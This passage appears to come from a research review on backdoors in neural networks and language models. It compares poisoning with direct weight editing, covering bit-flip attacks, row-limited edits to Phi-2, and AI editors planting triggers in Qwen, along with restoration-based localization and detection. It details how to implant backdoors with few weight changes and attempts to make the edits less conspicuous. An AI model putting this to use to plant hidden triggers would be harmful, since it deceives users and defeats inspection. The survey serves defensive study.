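Rakin and colleagues highlight a backdoor made by flipping 84 of 88 million bits, but it lowered clean accuracy by almost ten percentage points. A version that changed about 100 weights lowered clean accuracy by less than three points.

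Similar objectives can therefore produce a change spread across a network or confined to 100 weights in one layer, depending on the limit. Comparing the two attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, though, because Garg and colleagues used a fixed patch as the trigger, while Rakin and colleagues fitted the trigger to the chosen neurons. A fitted or larger trigger can produce part of the effect that would otherwise require larger weight changes. If a trigger could raise the five strongest activations in the earlier example from 3 to 10, each weight would need to change by only 0.2 instead of 0.67. In the experiments, with the number of changed weights held at about 145, enlarging the trigger from 6 to 12 percent of the image raised attack success from 89 to 96 percent and clean accuracy from 77 to 91 percent.

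Rakin and colleagues compare the 150 weights their attack changes with 5,120 for an earlier attack and 11 million for poisoning. They write that their attack changes about six million times fewer weights than poisoning, but 11 million divided by 150 is about 73,000. These totals mostly reflect which weights each method could change. Poisoned training can change every weight, and the 5,120 is probably the whole final layer, since a layer with 512 inputs and ten classes has exactly that many weights.

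On house numbers, attack success was 74 percent with 150 weights changed, 76 percent with 5,120 changed, and 99.98 percent with poisoning. Clean accuracy fell from 99.6 percent to about 75 percent in both cases with limited weight changes, but barely fell with poisoning. Changing 34 times as many weights made almost no difference, so the number of weights was probably not the main obstacle. The main obstacle may have been restricting the changes to the end of the network, or the choice of trigger.

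An attacker can also limit how many weights change in each layer. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes retraining that changes a fixed number of weights in every layer, either those with the largest gradients or a single contiguous block. The attacker's rule therefore divides the changes equally among the layers in both cases, and clusters them within each layer in the second. In the experiments, some layers mattered more than others, but an inspector would not see this from the number of changes in each layer.

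### A few rows of a language model

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, limited which weights could change at each step instead of limiting the final total. Each step changes only the row of weights with the largest gradient. It took 300 steps to make Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, write a short marker word after the trigger. The edits changed 6,092 weights, or about 0.0002 percent, an even smaller share than Lazarus changed.

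The rule allowed changes to up to 300 different rows, but the actual changes were much more concentrated. They were all in the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token, and the output projection, which scores each token as a candidate for the next one. Each row in these matrices has 2,560 numbers in Phi-2, so 6,092 changes would fit into three rows. Three rows also stood out when Tanveer compared the edited model with the original. Gradient descent seems to have changed the same few rows repeatedly, which the one-row rule does not require. Rounding may also have erased smaller changes elsewhere.

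Those rows are convenient places for a backdoor. The model uses a token's embedding row only when that token appears in the input, so changing the trigger's row cannot affect text without the trigger. Changing a row of the output projection mainly makes the model more or less likely to write one particular token. Tanveer does not say which tokens the changed rows belong to, but the trigger and the marker word are the obvious candidates. If so, the backdoor needs few changes partly because of how language models store their vocabulary, and a backdoor with a more complicated output might need more. In a separate run, Phi-2 had not produced a longer structured output after 10,000 steps.

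The edit had very little measurable effect on ordinary text. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.000015. But eight prompts are far too few to show that the model behaves normally in general, and Tanveer measured predictions within the prompts without comparing complete answers or performance on tasks.

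How much of a model an edit changes is a poor guide to its side effects. In Phi-4-mini, the edit changed only one matrix, but the model's perplexity on the same prompts rose from 33 to 10,894.

### Eighteen models and their small weights

Tanveer tried the method on 18 models from 14 architecture families. In the main runs, eight produced the complete marker word. Two more, OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b, did so with steps twice as large. Gemma-2-2B failed with the trigger used in its main run but succeeded with three others.

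These results are weak evidence about whether some architectures are harder to backdoor. Most models had only one run, and the runs differed in trigger, number of steps and which matrices could change. The run on Mamba-2, which is not a transformer, stopped after 108 steps. The attempt on Gemma-4-31B also failed here, but Lazarus has succeeded on a Gemma 4 model.

A model with many unused weights might be easier to edit. Tanveer counted a row as dormant if at least 80 percent of its weights were smaller than a threshold, here 0.01.

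| Model | Dormant rows (%) | Wrote the marker word? |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.009 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.03 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | Yes |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.40 | No |
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Phi-2 | 0.85 | Yes |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.83 | With larger steps |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.02 | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.5 | With three of four triggers |

The number of dormant rows did not consistently predict success. Phi-4-mini had almost none and was easy to edit, while Qwen2.5-3B had hundreds of times as many and was not easy to edit. This definition of dormancy considers only the size of the weights. A neuron with small weights can still be very active if its inputs are large, and it can matter a lot if later layers amplify its output. Some models may also use smaller weights throughout.

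Tanveer also tried to make the edits less conspicuous by spreading them over more rows, capping how far any row could stand out, or penalizing concentrated changes. None of the nine completed runs produced the marker word, even though the runs on Phi-2 lasted 2,000 steps and 300 had been enough before. On Llama-3.2-3B, three different constraints ended with exactly the same very low score, which suggests that the optimization made no progress from its starting point. These failures don't show that the backdoor has to be concentrated, because another optimizer might do better under the same constraints, and Garg and colleagues easily spread a backdoor over much smaller networks.

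### Neurons picked before retraining

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) choose a neuron before they design the trigger. They pick a layer and usually choose the neuron with the largest sum of absolute incoming weights. They then search for a trigger that activates this neuron as strongly as possible, and retrain only the later layers to connect the neuron to the target class. In a face recognition network, the finished trigger raised the chosen neuron's activation from 0 to 107.

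They had first tried to work in the other direction, starting with an arbitrary trigger and looking for neurons in the trained network that already responded to it. They increased those neurons' weights to the target class, but attack success reached only 64 percent and clean accuracy fell to 65 percent. Their explanation was that many neurons respond slightly to an arbitrary trigger and none of them has a strong effect. The strong response of one neuron in the finished attack is therefore something the attacker designed. (Hong and colleagues later got around this problem by changing the neurons' incoming weights too.)

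The choice of layer also affects where the changes end up. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, examined two speech recognition networks released by the attack's creators. The chosen neurons were in the fourth convolutional layer of the first network and the first fully connected layer of the second. The target class's average weight in the final layer rose in both, but almost twice as much in the second network. Fields and colleagues point out that retraining leaves every layer before the chosen neurons unchanged, so picking a later layer confines the backdoor to fewer layers. The two networks also had different triggers, because each trigger was built for its own neurons.

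Gradient descent can also insert a backdoor without leaving the target class with an unusually high average weight. When Fields and colleagues penalized that high average while training poisoned traffic-sign networks, the average returned to normal. Attack success fell only from 99.1 to 98.3 percent, and clean accuracy from 97.6 to 95.8 percent. But many of the target class's weights shifted to the same small negative value, which did not happen in the networks trained without the penalty.

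A backdoor built around a chosen neuron may not depend on that neuron alone. For comparison, Liu, Ma and colleagues built a trigger for a randomly selected neuron in the face network, but the trigger did not activate it. After retraining, the attack still succeeded on 47 percent of faces from the original dataset and 99.7 percent of faces from another, so other neurons must have carried the signal.

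Networks made this way could inflate the evidence that backdoors sit in single neurons. ABS looks for a neuron that can set off the backdoor on its own, and this attack trains a connection from a chosen neuron to the target class. A high detection rate on such networks would partly confirm that the attack worked as designed. This concern applies to ABS because its test set included networks made with this attack, and the two papers share five authors.

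However, Liu, Lee and colleagues averaged the results for these networks separately from those for the poisoned ones, so their evidence that ordinary poisoning produces neurons able to set off a backdoor does not depend on the 2018 attack. On average, the networks with chosen neurons had more compromised neurons than the poisoned ones. A trigger optimized for one neuron may also strongly activate others, and retraining can then connect all of them to the target class.

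## Poisoning and direct editing compared on the same models

Insertion methods are hard to compare across studies because the networks, triggers and tests usually differ. Wang and colleagues removed most of these differences. They put the same backdoor into copies of the same trained network in two ways, by further training on poisoned data and by having a language model rewrite some of the weights. Editing changed far fewer weights than poisoning, but this difference is poor evidence about how compact the learned backdoors are.

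### Three networks and three triggers

The first model is a small fully connected network that classifies MNIST digits. A white three-by-three-pixel patch in the lower right corner should make it output "0". The second is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where a four-by-four patch in the same corner should produce "airplane". The third is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model with about 494 million weights, which sorts articles from the AG News dataset into four topics. Adding the word "flag" to the end of an article should make it output "Sports".

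The editors had access to the weights, a description of the backdoor, Qwen's vocabulary and, for the two image networks, public reference material. Wang and colleagues tested each network only after the editor had finished and did not share the results with them.

Wang and colleagues poisoned the clean networks by continuing to train them, with the trigger added to 5 percent of the training images in the two image tasks. They made the Qwen comparison twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with low-rank adapters. The edits in the table are by GPT-6 Astra, the only one of five editors that succeeded on all three networks.

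| Network | Change made | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Weights changed | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Clean training | 0.58 | 94.99 | 212,248 | 90.26 |
| | Then poisoning | 99.82 | 95.19 | 214,748 | 91.33 |
| | Or then editing | 100 | 94.99 | 6 | <0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | Clean training | 1.29 | 91.96 | 11,183,582 | 100 |
| | Then poisoning | 94.58 | 90.67 | 11,183,562 | >99.99 |
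| | Or then editing | 100 | 90.53 | 83,407 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | Clean training | 0.94 | 94.79 | 494,032,259 | >99.99 |
| | Then poisoning | 100 | 94.02 | 493,250,673 | 99.84 |
| | Or then editing | 100 | 94.50 | 119,300 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, adapters | Clean training | 0.58 | 95.35 | 341,676,677 | 69.16 |
| | Then poisoning | 100 | 94.86 | 477,539,617 | 96.66 |
| | Or then editing | 100 | 95.16 | 564,740 | 0.11 |

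Poisoning changed about 36,000 times as many weights as direct editing did in the MNIST network, 134 times as many in ResNet-18, and 4,100 times as many in the fully fine-tuned Qwen.

### Why the ratios do not measure localization

Restoring all the changed weights gives back the clean network, so each count is an upper bound on the number of weights that must be restored to remove the backdoor. Restoring six weights is enough for the edited MNIST network. For the poisoned one, the bound is 214,748, but restoring far fewer might be enough.

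The bound is loose because clean training alone also changed most of the weights in every network, including 90 percent in the MNIST network. Subtracting the number of weights changed by clean training from the number changed by poisoning does not isolate the backdoor either, because the difference is 2,500 for the MNIST network, −20 for ResNet-18 and about −780,000 for the fully fine-tuned Qwen. A closer control would continue training each clean network on clean data for as long as the poisoning lasted, but this would probably also change nearly every weight.

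With adapters, poisoning changed about 136 million more weights than clean training did, which is almost exactly the number of weights in Qwen's embedding table. The rest of the model has too few weights to account for the poisoned total, so the poisoned run must have changed most of the table, while the clean run probably did not change it. A one-word trigger does not require new vectors for 150,000 tokens, so the difference more likely comes from how the two runs were configured or saved than from the backdoor.

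Astra's six-weight edit may also rely on weights it did not change. The MNIST patch covers nine pixels, so the six changed weights cannot include a connection from every pixel. The backdoor must therefore detect only part of the patch or use connections the network already had. The edit probably did not lower accuracy because ordinary digits leave that corner black. CIFAR-10 photographs have ordinary content there, and the ResNet-18 edit lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

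### Different editors, different counts

All five editors reached 100 percent attack success on the MNIST network, with the same clean accuracy and false positive rate. They changed between 6 and 8,475 weights.

| Editor | MNIST: weights changed | ResNet-18: attack success (%) | ResNet-18: clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-18: false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100 | 90.53 | 1.76 |
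| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100 | 83.54 | 2.03 |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100 | 85.83 | 4.71 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.29 | 91.60 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100 | 69.47 | 24.41 |

All five MNIST edits started from the same network, used the same trigger and produced the same result, so the count depends on the editor and is not a property of the task or the network.

On ResNet-18, DeepSeek changed 29,769 weights, about a third as many as Astra, but did far more damage. Its edited network classified nearly a quarter of clean images from other classes as "airplane", so some of its perfect attack success probably comes from a general bias toward that class. On Qwen, Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights, but its attack succeeded only 0.99 percent of the time.

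Wang and colleagues made each editing request only once, so Astra might need to change 600 weights on a second attempt. Its three successful Qwen edits each started from a different version of the model and changed between 119,300 and 564,740 weights.

Wang and colleagues also examined how two Qwen edits might work. In notes on one, Sol proposed using the trigger's predictable position at the end of the article, just before the fixed text that asks for a topic. In the other, by DeepSeek, the changes were most concentrated in the last attention module. Neither observation is causal evidence, and both editors failed on Qwen in the main comparison. To locate the backdoors, Wang and colleagues would have needed to apply the same pruning or patching to the poisoned and edited networks, much as Hong and colleagues fine-pruned their poisoned and handcrafted pairs.

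### Swapping layers with a clean copy

Each poisoned network has a clean starting version, so an experimenter could still measure causally where the backdoor sits by restoring some of the clean weights and checking whether the backdoor survives. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this one layer at a time in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*. They wanted an attack that alters as few layers as possible in federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model and a server combines the results.

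They trained a clean network, then continued training a copy on poisoned data, so the two networks were related in the same way as Wang and colleagues' clean and poisoned networks. They then replaced each layer of the poisoned network with its clean counterpart and ranked the layers by how much each replacement reduced attack success. Finally, they copied poisoned layers into the clean network in that order until the clean network reached 95 percent of the poisoned network's attack success.

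In a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, replacing the weights of the first fully connected layer with clean ones disabled the backdoor, and copying only the poisoned version of that layer into the clean network transferred it. But by the dimensions Zhuang and colleagues list, that layer has about 98 percent of the network's weights, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor sits in a small part of the network.

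Their ResNet-18 experiments are close to those of Wang and colleagues, with the same dataset and a slightly larger square in the same corner. Transferring the backdoor took about 9 percent of the layers for fixed patterns like this square, 41 percent for triggers generated by a second network, and 7 percent for a photo filter. The selected layers always included the final layer for fixed patterns, but not for the filter. The trigger therefore affects how many layers carry the backdoor, and which ones, even when the architecture and dataset stay the same.

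The backdoor in Wang and colleagues' poisoned ResNet-18 may therefore also depend on only a few layers, although poisoning changed nearly every weight. Even then, the number of weights it depends on would still be unknown, because ResNet-18's layers vary so much in size that four of them can hold less than 1 percent of its weights or about three quarters, depending on which four are chosen.

The number of selected layers also depended on training settings. At a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from 7 to 10 when Zhuang and colleagues lengthened training from 20 to 50 passes over the data, but at 0.1 it stayed at 4 or 5. They also report that networks with different starting weights usually had the same critical layers, which would help answer a question that Wu and Wang's pruning experiments left open. However, their caption for these results describes repeated analyses from the same starting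 weights, so they may not have tested different ones.

The procedure may not find the smallest set of layers, because it ranks them by their individual effects and adds them without checking whether the earlier ones are still needed.

### Restoring weights in language models

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, reset individual weights instead of whole layers. They took versions of BERT fine-tuned on poisoned text and returned a random share of the weights to their pretrained values. When the trigger was a word in movie reviews, keeping about 30 percent of the poisoned weights removed the backdoor. It also removed much of the accuracy on clean reviews, but a short fine-tuning on clean reviews largely restored it. In a harder case, where the trigger was a sentence and the model had to compare pairs of texts, attack success stayed above 70 percent however many poisoned weights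 they kept.

Resetting random weights is a crude way to locate a backdoor. Both the backdoor and the ordinary task fail when most of their weights are reset, so the result mainly shows which is more robust, not which weights either one needs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared insertion methods more directly, using seven models. Four learned the backdoor from ordinary poisoned data. For the other three, the attacker also manipulated the trigger word's embedding. Fine-pruning alone left attack success at 100 percent in all seven. When the researchers first reset the 200 word embeddings that had changed most relative to the words' frequency, and then applied fine-pruning, attack success stayed at 100 percent in the four ordinary models but fell to about 11 percent on average in the other three.

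In one of the three models, the attack changed only the trigger's embedding, so the result just reflects the attacker's choice. The other two are more informative because the attacker trained them on poisoned data after giving the trigger word a starting vector based on words that express sentiment. Training could have built the backdoor elsewhere, as it did in the ordinary models, but the backdoor still depended on the embeddings. The trigger's starting vector can apparently determine which weights a learned backdoor relies on.

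Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that the weights that show a trigger most clearly may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. He fine-tuned small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. He froze the embeddings, so the backdoor had to form in other weights. He then calculated how much fine-tuning had changed the early layers' response to each token in the vocabulary, compared with the change in clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word or word piece came from the trigger.

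Yet when Khilar restored all the weights he had scanned to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97 percent of the time. He had scanned only the input matrices of every second layer up to layer 8, so the layers in between kept their poisoned weights. But the backdoor also seemed to be stored redundantly, since it still worked whichever four consecutive layers he reset. To stop it in three models, he had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, counting from the input.

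Editing the same part of the network worked much better than restoring its weights. Khilar edited the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the top-ranked token, which reduced average attack success from 100 to 14 percent over 17 models. This edit blocks both a layer's original response to the word and whatever poisoning added. Restoring the layer's weights removes only the addition, and later layers can probably still use the original response to recognize the trigger. The edit's effect was not entirely specific to the top-ranked token, since doing the same with a random token reduced attack success to 65 percent.

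### Subtracting a clean model trained on the same task

Khilar and Zhang and colleagues restored weights to their pre-fine-tuning values, which removes what the model learned about the ordinary task along with the backdoor. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Both were fine-tuned on the same task, one with clean data and the other with poisoned data. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's should cancel most of the changes that the task required.

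The difference does contain the backdoor. As Pawlak and colleagues added larger multiples of it to the clean model, attack success rose sharply and clean accuracy stayed about the same. But the difference was no more concentrated than ordinary fine-tuning. Their sparsity score $H$ can be converted into the effective number of changes used earlier for Garg and colleagues' attack, as a share of all weights:

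$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx (1-H)^2$$

For a simple fixed trigger and a task with 100 classes, this gives 45 percent both for the difference and for ordinary clean fine-tuning.

Two training runs on the same data usually end with slightly different weights, for instance because they see the examples in a different order, so the 45 percent figure does not show that the backdoor is spread over that share of the weights. Suppose a model has a million weights, a backdoor changes 100 of them by 0.05, and random variation changes each of the others by 0.001. The effective number of changes is then about 808,000, although restoring those 100 weights would remove the backdoor.

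Having several clean models makes it easier to separate the backdoor from normal variation. Khilar found that fine-tuning had changed the responses of two unrelated clean models to largely the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.78. In three models where he tested both methods, a trigger token never ranked first by raw change, but one always did when each token's change was compared with its normal variation among clean models.

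In a related approach, Pawlak and colleagues subtracted several clean models from one poisoned model and kept only the weights that differed in the same direction every time. They then averaged the resulting model with nine clean ones, which normally destroys a simple backdoor. On the two image datasets they tested, the attack succeeded 12 and 29 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 percent when they kept the same number of weights at random. The consistent weights therefore carry more of the backdoor than randomly chosen ones. But they also include chance differences from the single poisoned run, because these are in the same direction relative to every clean model. Repeating the poisoned training with other random seeds would help remove these chance differences.

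### How few trained weights might be enough

Research on ordinary skills suggests the number could be very small. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and searched for a few fine-tuned weights that would reproduce the skill when copied into the pretrained model. Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 percent, recovered at least about 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy on most tasks. On AG News, the dataset Wang and colleagues used for Qwen, the model with the copied weights scored 91.1 percent, compared with 92.7 percent after full fine-tuning.

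Copying the weights that had changed most worked much worse at this size. The result also depended on the optimizer. After training with AdamW, a common choice for language models, Panigrahi and colleagues found no small set of weights that worked well unless they had penalized the total change in the weights during fine-tuning. So two models could learn the same skill from the same data but need different numbers of weights to transfer it.

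The same search would work on Wang and colleagues' poisoned Qwen. It would copy a few of that model's weights into the clean starting model and look for the smallest set that transfers the backdoor. One could reasonably compare the size of that set with the 119,300 weights Astra changed. The search would need a control, though, because it uses gradient descent to choose among hundreds of millions of weights, and choosing weights can itself create an ability, as Guo and colleagues found when they rearranged the weights of ordinary networks. Running the search on two clean Qwen models would show whether it can create a working backdoor from models that were never trained to have one.
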